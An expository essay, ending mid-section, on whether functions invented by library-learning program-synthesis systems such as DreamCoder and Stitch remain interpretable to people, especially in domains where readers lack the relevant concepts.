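# Whether Abstractions Invented by Machines Stay Readable in Domains People Do Not Yet Understand

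## What an invented abstraction is, and what it means to read one

Program synthesis is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine learns by writing computer programs. A person supplies a task, usually as a few example inputs with their correct outputs, and the system looks for a program that produces those outputs from those inputs. Since about 2010, several research groups have built systems that also extend the language they write in. When the same piece of code appears in many solutions, the system stores it as a new function and uses that function in later programs. Such a function is an invented abstraction, and the growing collection of them is a library. Researchers call this procedure library learning.

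The people who build these systems often describe the results as interpretable. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) compares its system's layers of functions with the layers of a neural network and calls the functions "naturally interpretable and explainable by humans". *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) makes a similar claim about learned rules written in logic, arguing that logic resembles natural language. But the best-known successes are rediscoveries, such as Newton's law of gravitation, and the people who read them already had the concept. It is much less clear whether people could read an abstraction from a field they do not yet understand, where a machine might define something useful that nobody has a word for. No known study tests this directly.

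### Solving tasks from primitives

A program-writing system starts with primitives, which are basic operations such as adding two numbers, comparing them, or taking the first item of a list. It tries combinations of these, roughly from shortest to longest, and keeps the ones that reproduce every example in the task. The preference for short programs matters because many programs can fit the same few examples. For instance, a program that just lists the given inputs with their outputs fits them all but is useless on a new input.

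The trouble with this method is the number of candidates. Ellis and colleagues put the difficulty of the search at roughly breadth to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step and depth is the size of the program. If there are 20 symbols to choose from and the solution is 10 symbols long, there are 20¹⁰ possible strings, about ten trillion. If the system already has a function that shortens the solution to 5 symbols, it has 21 symbols to choose from, but only 21⁵ possible strings, about four million. These figures are crude, because many of the strings are not valid programs and the system must first get the function, normally by solving easier tasks. But they show why abstractions are useful. In DreamCoder, a program that sorts a list takes five function calls with the learned library. Ellis and colleagues rewrote the same program in primitives and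 got 32 calls, which by their estimate brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find.

A system invents abstractions to make search feasible. If people can also read them, that is a welcome by-product, but it needs separate evidence.

### Description length

A system needs some rule for deciding which fragments deserve to become functions. The usual rule is easiest to see on a toy example. Suppose a system has solved three tasks. Each task supplies two whole numbers, x and y, and asks for true or false as the answer. The three programs, with each operation written before the things it applies to, are:

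```
(and (> x 30) (in y 4 6 9 11))
(and (= x 30) (in y 4 6 9 11))
(and (> x 15) (in y 4 6 9 11))
```

The primitive `in` checks whether y equals any of the numbers after it. Leaving out the brackets, each program has 10 symbols, which makes 30 in all. The last 6 symbols are the same every time. The system stores them under a placeholder name and rewrites the programs:

```
fn_1 = (in y 4 6 9 11)

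(and (> x 30) fn_1)
(and (= x 30) fn_1)
(and (> x 15) fn_1)
```

Each program now has 5 symbols and the definition has 6, so the total has fallen from 30 to 21. This total is the description length: the size of the library plus the size of the programs written with it. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, write the rule as a choice of the function f that minimises

|f| + Σ |rewrite(π)|

where |f| is the size of the definition and the sum runs over all the programs π after the system has rewritten them with f.

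In the toy example, replacing a fragment of s symbols that occurs n times saves n(s − 1) − s symbols. When s = 6, replacing a single occurrence adds a symbol, while replacing two saves 4 and replacing three saves 9. The rule therefore favours fragments that are both long and frequent. Real systems measure size in more detail. Stitch, the tool presented in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022), gives each kind of symbol its own weight and also counts every argument a new function takes. If the toy programs had to pass y to `fn_1` explicitly, each would have 6 symbols and the total would be 24, which is still a saving.

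Stitch can also find fragments that match only in part. In one example from Bowers and colleagues, three arithmetic programs contain 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + x) and 3 + x × (2 + 1). These expressions all differ, but each adds 3 to a product, so Stitch defines a function `fn0` as 3 + α × β, where α and β are gaps. There is no ordinary word for "three plus the product of two things", but Stitch can define the function without one.

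Ellis and colleagues state the same rule in terms of probability. Every program has a probability under the current library, longer programs are less probable, and a program's description length is the negative logarithm of its probability. If 20 symbols are equally likely, each takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and the description length of the toy example falls from about 130 bits to about 92.

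This arithmetic does not measure whether a person can read a fragment, and it scores the fragment only on tasks the system has already solved. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies the harder case in which a learner has to form abstractions one at a time without knowing which tasks will come next. A fragment that recurs in a small set of tasks may do so only because of which tasks happen to be in the set, so it may have no meaning for a reader to find.

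### The same definition under two names

Here is the toy abstraction again, once under its placeholder and once under an English name:

```
fn_1             = (in y 4 6 9 11)
thirty_day_month = (in y 4 6 9 11)
```

A computer runs both in the same way, and both have a description length of 21, because a name counts as one symbol however it is spelled. A person learns much more from the second line, which shows that y is a month and x is a day. The three programs pick out dates that cannot exist, the last day of a month, and the second half of a month.

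Stitch by itself does not give its abstractions meaningful names. In a set of text-editing tasks, it extracted the fragment "a or e or i or o or u" and labelled it `fn_42`. Grand and colleagues then gave a language model examples of the fragment in use and asked for a readable name. It returned `vowel_regex` (a regex, or regular expression, is a pattern for matching text).

The same gap exists in inductive logic programming, where a system learns logical rules from examples and from relations that a person has supplied. The counterpart of library learning in this field is predicate invention, in which the system introduces a relation that was not in its starting vocabulary and gives it a label such as `inv1`. As an example of a learned rule, Cropper and Dumančić use the rule that a person is happy if that person is a lego builder and enjoys lego. This rule is easy to read, but it would be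 much harder to read if the two conditions were called `p1` and `p2`, even though the logic would be identical. AI researchers have long disputed how much of the readability of symbolic models comes from their labels.

### Four tests of reading

The word "interpretable" covers several achievements that can come apart, and it helps to test for them separately.

*Tracing* an abstraction means following its definition down to the primitives. This takes one step for `fn_1` but can take many in a deep library, and the result may be hard to read. Ellis and colleagues call the 32-call version of their sorting program "long and cryptic". *Predicting* means working out the output for a new input. Anyone who understands `in` can say that `fn_1` gives true when y is 9 and false when y is 10.

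To *identify* an abstraction is to say what it stands for. Without a label, a reader can trace `(in y 4 6 9 11)` completely, predict it without error, and still not know that it concerns the calendar. A reader who recognizes the thirty-day months also knows several things that are not in the definition, namely that y will never be 13, that February will need separate treatment, and that the function is no use for dates in the Islamic calendar.

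To *explain* an abstraction is to say why it works. In the toy example, checking for those four numbers gives the right answers in all three tasks because a month with thirty days has no 31st. A fuller explanation would draw on Roman history to say why April, June, September and November have thirty days. Many people could identify the list from the nursery rhyme without being able to explain it.

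Programmers who take over other people's code know the gap between tracing and identifying. In *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding* (1993), Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster compared a program's code, which requests a seat on a flight, checks that the seat is available and then reserves it for a customer, with the plain remark that the program "reserves an airline seat". They argued that no algorithm can get from code to such remarks with complete confidence, because nothing connects operations on numbers and data structures with airline seats in advance. People guess by reading the function names and comments first, noticing which statements are grouped together, and drawing on what they know about the business the program serves.

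Biggerstaff and colleagues made an exception for concepts that belong to programming itself, such as searching, sorting or numerical integration. A reader, or even a parser, can recognise these almost entirely from the pattern of the algorithm. Any programmer can recognise a function that sorts a list, even if it has no name. A library of sorting and filtering functions is therefore a rather easy case, and people's success in reading one is weak evidence that they can read abstractions whose meaning lies outside the code.

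### The contrast with neural representations

A neural network that had learned the same three tasks would contain no line corresponding to `fn_1`. It would turn x and y into a long list of numbers, called activations, by multiplying and adding with weights learned during training. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and a common view is that concepts correspond to directions in this space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a picture of the Matterhorn, whose point lies far along the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak. The date network might have a direction along which the points for months 4, 6, 9 and 11 lie further out than the rest.

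If such a direction exists, a researcher has to find it and work out what it represents by looking at the inputs that produce high values along it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds the causal requirement that strengthening or suppressing the direction should change the behaviour that goes with the concept it is thought to represent.

Finding the direction is difficult, partly because a network can store many more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n directions that are all at right angles to one another. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that if a small overlap ε is allowed between any two directions, the number that fit grows exponentially with ε²n, and the overlaps do little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at a time. This arrangement is called superposition. Researchers also disagree about which objects to look for.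 According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), "feature" may refer to a single neuron, a direction, an element of a dictionary that a second network has learned from the activations, or a node in a circuit, and this loose usage reflects a real dispute about the right level of analysis.

Anyone can inspect a network's weights and, with patience, follow the arithmetic from input to output. But the network has no self-contained written definition that fixes exactly what belongs to a concept. An invented abstraction does, which makes it easier to trace and, as long as the definition is short, easier to predict.

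The two seem much more similar when it comes to identifying. The language model that named the vowel fragment worked partly from examples of its use, and people who label a direction in a network also work from examples. In both cases, the concept has to come from a person or model that already has it.

### Three degrees of unfamiliarity

How much that dependence matters varies with how unfamiliar the subject is. It matters least when the concept already has a name, as with the thirty-day months, the vowels and the rediscovered laws of physics. To identify such an abstraction, the reader only has to match its definition with something already known.

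In the next case, people know the domain but the concept is new. Cropper and Dumančić describe a 1992 study in which a logic-learning system named Golem compared drugs by their activity. One of its rules ranks drug A above drug B when B has no chemical groups substituted at positions 4 and 5 and has a group of flexibility above 6 at position 3, while A's group at position 3 is less flexible than B's, has a polarisability of 1 and donates no hydrogen. The combination has no name and may not stand for any single thing, but a chemist knows what each condition measures and so where to start looking. Similarly, if the list in the toy example had been 2, 5 and 11, a reader who knew that y was a month could still ask what February, May and November have in common.

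In the extreme case, even the quantities are unfamiliar. Suppose that y is a reading from an instrument whose relation to anything else nobody has worked out, or a number that another machine has computed. The definition `(in y 4 6 9 11)` is still as easy to trace and predict as before. But a reader no longer has anything to ask about 4, 6, 9 and 11, and also lacks the clues that Biggerstaff and colleagues describe, because nobody has the knowledge of the business that those clues depend on. An English name would not help much either, because someone would have to coin it, and it would only be a placeholder until people had learned what goes with it.

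A domain is unfamiliar when its readers have no words for its important regularities. It may involve new concepts, unfamiliar quantities or both. The question is which of the four tests people could still pass on abstractions that a machine invents in such a domain, and whether a written definition would help them more than a neural representation of the same regularity. Tracing should remain possible almost by construction, though nobody would have the patience to trace a long enough definition. Prediction probably depends on length in the same way. Identifying and explaining are much more doubtful, because readers have so far relied on concepts they already knew for both.

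## What researchers found when they read the libraries their systems had learned

Most of the evidence that invented abstractions are readable comes from researchers who read the libraries their own systems had learned. The best-known case is DreamCoder, which learned libraries for tasks as different as editing text, drawing pictures and fitting the equations of physics. How far its results apply to unfamiliar domains depends on how the system arrived at its functions and on what the people reading them already knew.

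### How DreamCoder builds a library

DreamCoder works in cycles of three phases. In the first, which Ellis and colleagues call waking, it searches for programs that solve a batch of tasks, using the primitives and any functions it has already invented. A neural network uses each task's examples to estimate which functions the solution is likely to contain. DreamCoder tries the most likely programs first and keeps up to five solutions for each task.

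The second phase, abstraction, extends the library by the description-length rule. Repeated text is not enough to go on here, because two programs can share an idea without sharing much code. The two solutions below, in a plainer notation than DreamCoder's own, double every number in a list and subtract one from every number:

```
double_all(xs) = if empty(xs) then [] else put(first(xs) + first(xs), double_all(rest(xs)))
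minus_one(xs)  = if empty(xs) then [] else put(first(xs) - 1, minus_one(rest(xs)))
```

Here `first` gives the first item of a list, `rest` gives the remaining items, `put` places an item at the front, and `[]` is the empty list. Each program calls itself to deal with the remaining items, so both go through the list one item at a time and differ only in what they do to each item. There are about 10¹⁴ equivalent ways of rewriting them, which DreamCoder can represent in a compact data structure within minutes. In one of these versions, the programs have a long piece in common that applies some function to every item of a list. Once DreamCoder has stored this piece, the solutions are much shorter:

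```
double_all(xs) = map(z → z + z, xs)
minus_one(xs)  = map(z → z - 1, xs)
```

The arrow shows what becomes of each item z. The stored piece is a function that programmers already have and call `map`.

The third phase, dreaming, trains the neural network. A typical set of 100 to 200 tasks is too small for this, so DreamCoder also assembles random programs from its library, runs them to create new tasks, and learns from their solutions. The network's skill has no written definition, so the library contains only part of what the system has learned. In the drawing and tower-building domains, the full system solved nearly all the test problems, while versions without the network or without new functions never solved more than 60%.

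Over several cycles, the functions build on one another. In the list domain, DreamCoder first invented a function that filters a list. It used this to build a function that finds the largest item, and used that to build one that finds the nth largest. It then sorted a list by taking the nth largest item for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The resulting program, the five-call sort mentioned earlier, is easy to follow only for a reader who understands the functions it is built from.

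### Rediscovering physics and functional programming

For the physics experiment, Ellis and colleagues took 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from "cheat sheets" for two American exams, the AP and the MCAT. DreamCoder received numbers that obeyed each equation and had to write a program that fitted them. It started with arithmetic and a few list operations, such as `map` and `fold`, which combines a list's items into a single result, but it had no built-in notion of vectors or forces.

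In the best of five runs, DreamCoder had solved 56 of the 60 tasks (93.3%) after eight cycles. Ellis and colleagues report an average of 84.3%. The system first invented operations on vectors, such as adding them and taking their dot product (multiplying the matching entries of two lists and summing the results). Later it invented a template that divides the product of two quantities by the square of a third. Newton's law of gravitation has this form, with two masses and a distance, and so does Coulomb's law of electric force, with two charges in place of the masses.

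A diagram of this library, reproduced in Chaudhuri's (2025) survey *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, gives some functions ordinary names, such as "dot product" and "inverse square", and labels others only with formulas, including ab/2, 2a/b and ab − cd. Anyone who knows algebra can work out the results of these formulas, but it is harder to say what they stand for. Half a product appears in the formulas for both kinetic energy and the area of a triangle. The expression ab − cd could be one component of the cross product of two vectors, or it could just be a difference that several equations happen to contain. So even in school physics, a useful function may have no obvious name.

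In another experiment, Ellis and colleagues removed most of the list operations too. They gave DreamCoder 12 primitives from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp, let it write programs that call themselves, and set it 20 exercises like those in introductory programming courses. They also switched off the neural network, since 20 problems are too few to train it. DreamCoder solved all the exercises in a run of about five days on 64 processors. It reinvented `fold` and then its counterpart `unfold`, which builds a list up from a starting value, and defined its other list functions in terms of these two. Computer scientists already knew this was possible and called the style "origami programming".

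Ellis and colleagues also ran EC2, the system on which they had based DreamCoder, on the same exercises, and it learned a different library. EC2 has a simpler method of finding shared code. It invented 14 functions where DreamCoder had invented 11, its functions were less general, and it failed on the harder exercises. Whether a library is elegant therefore depends on the learning system as well as on the tasks and primitives. EC2's library was a worse guide to the structure of the subject, and in an unfamiliar domain, someone who had read only that library might not know that a better one existed.

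### Why these libraries were readable

DreamCoder invented the vector operations and `fold` by itself, but people had made its task easier. The equations came from cheat sheets, which list the ones that physicists have found important and that teachers expect students to remember. The numbers for each task were generated from a known equation, so they already described the right quantities. Ellis and colleagues also used Planck units, in which Newton's gravitational constant equals 1, making it easier to find the form that the laws of gravitation and electrostatics share.

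They explain that the tasks must range from easy to hard and that the same abstractions should be useful throughout. For example, easy problems about lists would not prepare a system for hard problems about graphs. People who understand a subject can choose suitable tasks fairly easily. In an unfamiliar domain, they would have to guess which problems belong together, and a bad guess could leave the system with functions that reflect the choice of problems more than the subject.

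Ellis and colleagues inspected the libraries themselves, and they already knew the tasks and which concepts a textbook would use to solve them. Someone with that knowledge can often guess what a function does from the tasks in which it appears, before studying its definition.

Even so, Ellis and colleagues expressed doubt about how readable some functions were. In the drawing domain, DreamCoder learned routines for polygons, circles and spirals, and one that repeats any drawing around a centre. The 2021 version of the paper also mentions "more surprising routines", labelled "s-curve" and "arc", and describes them as possibly "less interpretable", although the system used them in many drawings. These routines are the closest thing in the experiments to abstractions for which people had no ready-made concept.

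Grand and colleagues later judged DreamCoder's libraries in general more harshly. They called them "not necessarily interpretable" and said that deciphering them takes both domain expertise and knowledge of lambda calculus, the notation in which DreamCoder writes its programs. This criticism served as an argument for LILO, which adds readable names to the functions, but it was not simply a rival group's view, since Joshua Tenenbaum is an author of both papers. Readers can learn the notation, but the need for domain expertise is a more serious obstacle because nobody has that expertise in an unfamiliar domain.

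### An unfamiliar pattern made of familiar parts

Ellis and colleagues discuss one concept that they expect people to find unfamiliar. In one experiment, they gave DreamCoder five strings of text from a spreadsheet column, and it had to infer the pattern behind them. One column contained strings such as -00:16:05.9, -00:19:52.9 and -00:33:24.7. DreamCoder inferred a pattern that produces new strings such as -00:93:53.2 and occasional near misses such as -00:23=43.3. They write that people can still "readily learn and generalize" the concept from a few examples.

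The researchers report no test of this with human readers, though it is plausible. But the strings look very much like times in hours, minutes and seconds, with a minus sign in front. Someone who reads them that way will expect the middle number to stay below 60 and will reject -00:93:53.2, which DreamCoder's pattern allows. That reader has learned a different concept from the one the machine learned. The example supports a fairly modest claim, that people can learn a new combination of parts they already know. It also suggests that a familiar concept that nearly fits could keep a reader from noticing what the definition permits.

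### Relatives and prime numbers

The same reliance on known concepts appears in older research. A standard example of predicate invention starts with the relations *mother* and *father* and asks a logic-learning system to define *grandparent*. Without inventing anything, the system needs four rules, for the mother's mother, the mother's father, the father's mother and the father's father. With an invented relation it needs only three:

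```
grandparent(A,B) if inv1(A,C) and inv1(C,B)
inv1(A,B) if mother(A,B)
inv1(A,B) if father(A,B)
```

Readers can easily see that `inv1` means "parent", partly because the definition is short, but also because it uses the words *mother* and *father* and readers already have a concept that covers exactly these two cases. If placeholders replaced those words, the same rules could equally describe a trip with one change of planes, where each leg is with one of two airlines.

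Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the 1970s, started with about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly from set theory, and a few hundred rules of thumb for deciding what to explore. Lenat reported that it developed numbers, multiplication and prime numbers, and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A person watching the program could rename a concept when they recognised it. In 1984, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that the published descriptions did not make clear how AM had obtained these results and did not always match the program. If a person decides what a concept is and then describes how the machine found it, other people need the definitions and the code to separate the machine's contribution from the person's interpretation.

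The DreamCoder paper prints many of the system's definitions, so a reader can check that a function called "dot product" computes one. Such checks can establish that a readable function exists, but not how often an outsider would read such functions correctly, because the researchers kept no count of failed or mistaken readings and had no second group of readers to compare themselves with. The checks also cannot show whether readers learned a concept from a definition or recognised one they already knew. Showing that would require readers who did not have the concept beforehand and a test of what they could do with it afterwards. The researchers did not try to read a neural network trained on the same tasks, so their success does not show how much the written definitions helped.

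### Schank's primitives

A recent rediscovery comes from outside mathematics and programming. In the 1970s, the AI researcher Roger Schank proposed that the meaning of any sentence about an event can be broken down into about 11 basic actions. Giving, buying and stealing are all transfers of possession, which he called ATRANS. PTRANS is a change of location, and MTRANS is a transfer of information. Critics objected that the list was arbitrary and reflected Schank's own intuitions. The preprint *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (Balogh, 2026) tested whether a method similar to DreamCoder's would find the same actions by compression.

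Balogh represents an event as a list of facts that become true or stop being true. When John gives Mary a book, "John has book" disappears and "Mary has book" appears. The system starts with four general operators, which add a fact, remove one, move one from one person or thing to another, or change a value. If it often uses an operator with the same relation, it can create a specialised version. Describing the gift with the general moving operator takes 5 units, because the program must state the relation *has*. A version with *has* built in takes 4. The new operator adds 5 units to the library, so five uses save as much as it adds, and the data contained 110 events of this kind.

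On 500 artificial events, the system created operators that correspond to ATRANS, PTRANS and MTRANS. It kept one for eating and drinking, which Schank called INGEST, only on a larger dataset. Balogh concludes that Schank's primitives reflect real structure in events, but he had generated the events from templates such as "give", "walk" and "tell", which he had grouped under Schank's categories in advance. The data also included the relations *has*, *location* and *knows*. The system named its operators by joining existing labels, so `MOVE_PROP_has` is easy to read because a person had already written "has".

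The results on more natural data are less favourable to Schank. Balogh used 2,000 events from ATOMIC, a collection of everyday knowledge written by crowdworkers. His version of Schank's primitives, which included 7 of the 11, covered only 9.9% of the events. The most common learned operators were `CHANGE_wants`, `CHANGE_feels` and `CHANGE_is`, none of which is in Schank's list. But people had already drawn the distinctions behind these operators. ATOMIC's contributors had filled in separate fields for what people want, how they react and what they are like, and Balogh's conversion turned these fields into the relations *wants*, *feels* and *is*. The system determined which relations were frequent enough to get their own operators.

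Balogh's own figures weaken his strongest claim, that the operators are universal. He bases the claim on the finding that a library learned from one collection can describe events in another with less than one extra bit per event. But the four starting operators already describe ATOMIC events in 35.7 bits each, and the library learned from ATOMIC reduces this only to 35.0. The library learned from GLUCOSE, a collection based on short stories, also needs 35.7 bits, so it does no better than the starting operators. In the opposite direction, the library learned from ATOMIC achieves about a third of the possible saving on GLUCOSE events.

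One of the findings would hold even if every label were removed. The operator for possession takes a fact away from one person and gives it to another, while the operator for information adds a fact for the receiver and leaves the sender's knowledge unchanged. A reader who saw only `r1` and `r2` could still work out from the definitions alone that a giver loses the first and keeps the second. The reader would then know something true about an unnamed relation, but not enough to identify it as possession, because heat and electric charge also leave one place when they move to another.

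### Whether systems reuse what they invent

In all these readings, researchers assume that an invented function captures something general. They can partly check this without anyone reading the function, by counting how often the system reuses it. When a function appears in many solutions, a reader can compare its uses and look for what they have in common, but one that appears in a single solution may be just a fragment of it.

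In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) counted how often two systems reused libraries written by a language model. LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, which are small proven statements, for later use. It had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 were among those supplied to the model when it wrote the successful proofs in the released logs. Exactly one lemma appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in three. TroVE writes Python programs to solve mathematics problems. In a rerun on 3,201 questions, it produced a final library of 15 functions, and its correct solutions reused two of them, three times in total. One tests whether a number is prime and the other whether it is a perfect square, so the only functions reused were for concepts that already have well-known names.

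A language model might still benefit from an old lemma by adapting it. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) tested this in *LLM Library Learning Fails* by measuring how much of each lemma reappeared in LEGO-Prover's proofs. The model adapted lemmas for single problems, but the lemmas it had received were no more likely to resemble parts of two different proofs than lemmas it had never received. LEGO-Prover also used about 6 to 14 times as much computation per attempt as a simpler method without a library. Given equal computation, the simpler method did as well or better. With GPT-4o-mini, it solved 35.9% of the problems, while LEGO-Prover solved 17.5%.

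TroVE's advantage had a similar cause. Its creators had reported an accuracy of 20%, compared with 12% for the same model without a library. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, gave both versions 15 attempts per question and corrected an error in how TroVE chose its final answer. Accuracy was then 25% with a library and 24% without one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

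These results do not carry over directly to DreamCoder. LEGO-Prover and TroVE can store a function as soon as the model has written it, whereas compression normally rejects a fragment that occurs only once. DreamCoder also solved more test problems with its abstraction phase than without it. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that the mathematics questions may have had too little in common, since Python's standard libraries already cover most of what they share. Some evidence from language models is also positive. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025), choosing among candidate libraries by description length improved results on new problems, but these were "highly simple" problems about geometric drawings and dates. *VeriBase* (2026) describes a newer system, DreamProver, which uses a cycle like DreamCoder's to turn lemmas into a library for proving other theorems.

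In larger collections of machine-written mathematics, single-use pieces are still common. *Lean Census* (2026) examined libraries in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. In Mathlib, the reference library for Lean, 31% of the text belongs to definitions and theorems that the library uses exactly once. In two AI-generated libraries, Atlas and CSLib Frontier, the share is half or more, and most of these pieces are lemmas in chains where each lemma is used only to prove the next. The pieces that these two libraries reuse tend to be short. A person can trace a single-use lemma, and the computer has already checked that it is correct, but the lemma may not stand for anything beyond a step in one particular proof.

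## The argument that labels make symbolic models readable

Most of the learned definitions that people have read successfully contained some English words, such as *mother* and *father* in the rules for `inv1`. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that such words account for most of a symbolic model's readability, and that without them the model is about as hard to interpret as a neural network. His example is a causal diagram, though, and an invented function differs from one in ways that matter for the argument.

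### Random strings in place of words

A causal diagram consists of variables and arrows, and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. Wentworth uses a standard example from the work of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of these diagrams:

```
season    → sprinkler
season    → rain
sprinkler → wet
rain      → wet
wet       → slippery
```

The season affects both the rain and people's use of sprinklers, either of which can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. To calculate with the diagram, a computer also needs the probability of each variable's values, given the values of its direct causes. It then multiplies:

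P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

The result is the probability of one complete situation, such as a rainy spring day with the sprinkler off and a wet, slippery sidewalk. The words make no difference to the calculation. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe his sleep, with the season affecting room temperature and exercise, both of these affecting how well he sleeps, and his sleep affecting his productivity the next day. The variables could equally have random names:

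```
k7 → b2
k7 → t9
b2 → f4
t9 → f4
f4 → r1
```

A computer would draw the same conclusions from this version, but a person would have no idea that it was about sidewalks.

Wentworth considers the objection that causal diagrams were never meant to connect labels with real objects. He agrees, but replies that interpretability is about making this connection. When researchers find a neuron that responds reliably and specifically to trees, they count it as a success because they now know what the neuron corresponds to in the world. The equivalent task for a diagram is to erase the labels and work out what each variable stands for. Wentworth thinks the two tasks are basically identical and that people are no better at one than the other. A variable called "tree" needs the same checking as an unnamed neuron, because the name does not guarantee that the variable tracks trees.

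He is right that the mathematics does not depend on the labels. A reader can also learn some things from the diagram without them. For example, a reader who knows the value of `f4` can ignore `k7` when predicting `r1`, because `k7` affects `r1` only through `f4`. But the reader cannot tell from the unlabeled diagram that it describes a slippery sidewalk.

Several commenters on the post objected that labels are more than decoration. One argued that variables have labels because the data has them, so removing the labels turns a model of a known process into a model of an unknown one. Another gave examples of where labels might come from, such as a calendar for the season and a sensor on the valve for the state of the sprinkler. In a hand-built model, then, a label can stand for a way of measuring something.

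Wentworth argued that hand-built models are the wrong comparison because a symbolic system that solved the problems neural networks solve would have to generate much of its own structure. The variables it generated could not be traced to a calendar or sensor. A library-learning system falls between these cases, since people supply and label its inputs and the system defines the rest. Those labels can help people interpret its abstractions, but only if people know what the inputs are.

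### McDermott's wishful mnemonics

Suspicion of suggestive names goes back much further. In the 1970s, AI researchers often gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised the habit in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), calling the names "wishful mnemonics". He says, in a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question. He recommends calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone can still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

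McDermott also criticised the name of the General Problem Solver, an early AI program that he considered a rather stupid solver of puzzles. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes him as saying it should have been called "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". Mitchell finds the same problem in the names of AI tests. By 2021, machines had outscored people on tests named after reading comprehension and language understanding, but they could pass many of these tests by exploiting statistical shortcuts.

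Invented abstractions already have the kind of name McDermott wanted. Nobody is likely to overestimate `fn_42` because of its name. The risk returns when a person or a language model renames it `vowel_regex`. The fragment as written matches only lower-case a, e, i, o and u, but someone who trusted the name might expect it to match the first letter of "Apple".

McDermott's advice also suggests a limit to Wentworth's argument. Renaming a loop G0034 and then asking what it does makes little sense unless reading the code can help answer the question. "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" describes how the program works, and someone could in principle have written that description from the code without knowing the program's original name. Whether a person can do the same for an invented abstraction depends partly on how much code there is.

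### Five unlabelled parts or a trillion

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed with the main point of Wentworth's post but thought its title overstated it. He imagined solving the same problem with a probabilistic program that has M unlabelled parameters and a neural network that has N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic program is obviously easier to interpret. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, people cannot understand either model, and it hardly matters that one is a thousand times smaller. Byrnes suggested a more modest title, along the lines of "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too".

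Another commenter doubted that the symbolic model would usually be smaller. He expected flexible probabilistic models, whose size can grow with the data, to need about as many parameters as neural networks. He thought they could be much smaller when people understand the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in a physics experiment, or when the data is so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to learn. He offered no measurements, but his view is important here because people do not understand the process in an unfamiliar domain, so they could not supply the constraints. A system would have to find a compact description by itself, and there might not be one.

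A researcher who works on probabilistic programming, in which models are programs that make random choices, was more optimistic. She argued that a model's structure can be readable even when its names are uninformative. Her examples included a system that models measurements over time by combining standard patterns. People can inspect the programs it produces to judge whether a series is likely to be periodic, have a steady trend or change abruptly. This works because the system's designers chose building blocks with those meanings.

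She also listed three large symbolic models that she considered far more interpretable than neural networks, even though no single person could understand all of them: the Unity game engine, which simulates physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates light, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. These examples show that size alone does not make a model unreadable. But people wrote all three, using concepts they already had, such as collision, reflection and infection. She acknowledged that getting machines to build such models was the hard part and that program synthesis was still at an early stage.

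Wentworth had meanwhile extended his argument to code written by people. He said that variables in large programs often stop matching what their names suggest, and that many ordinary bugs are mismatches of this kind. He thought the problem would be much worse in a machine-generated system of the same size. Byrnes accepted that a small model of handwritten characters could have a readable structure, but doubted that a model of the whole world, perhaps a billion times more complicated, would stay readable.

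### What structure rules out

One commenter replied to Wentworth that structure makes a system easier to inspect because it limits what the system can compute. This argument does not depend on names or size. In the sidewalk diagram, for example, if each of the five variables has two values, there are 32 possible situations. A model that allowed any pattern among the variables would need 31 separate probabilities (the last one follows because they sum to 1). The diagram needs only 11 because it rules out some relationships, such as a direct effect of the season on slipperiness.

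The commenter argued that if researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out a known method of inference on a large diagram of this kind, they would regard it as great progress, even if most of the diagram remained obscure. People who build the diagram directly, the commenter said, already have this knowledge. Wentworth called this a decent argument and partly accepted it. He added that the diagram without the method of inference has much the same structure as a neural network, since both are circuits in which each part depends directly on only certain other parts.

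Invented functions have limits of the same kind. The toy abstraction `fn_1` from the calendar example takes only y as input, so changing x cannot affect its output. A reader can be sure of this without knowing that y is a month. In a typical neural network, a neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, so showing that an input makes no difference takes more work, even when some of the weights are tiny.

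Communications of the ACM's *Explainable AI (XAI)* makes a stronger claim, drawing on a 1988 argument by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn that neural networks lack symbols whose meanings combine as the symbols are combined by rules, so their internal representations are not signs of anything interpretable. If so, Wentworth's two tasks would not be equally hard, because the one for networks would be impossible. But researchers can find directions in networks that track recognisable concepts, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the claim. And a reader would not learn from the rules for combining `k7` with other symbols that `k7` is the season.

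### Running a function without a label

An anonymous function has something that the variable `k7` lacks. Here is a function in which even the primitives have placeholder names:

```
fn_7(a) = if p1(a) then p2 else p3(p4(a), fn_7(p5(a)))
```

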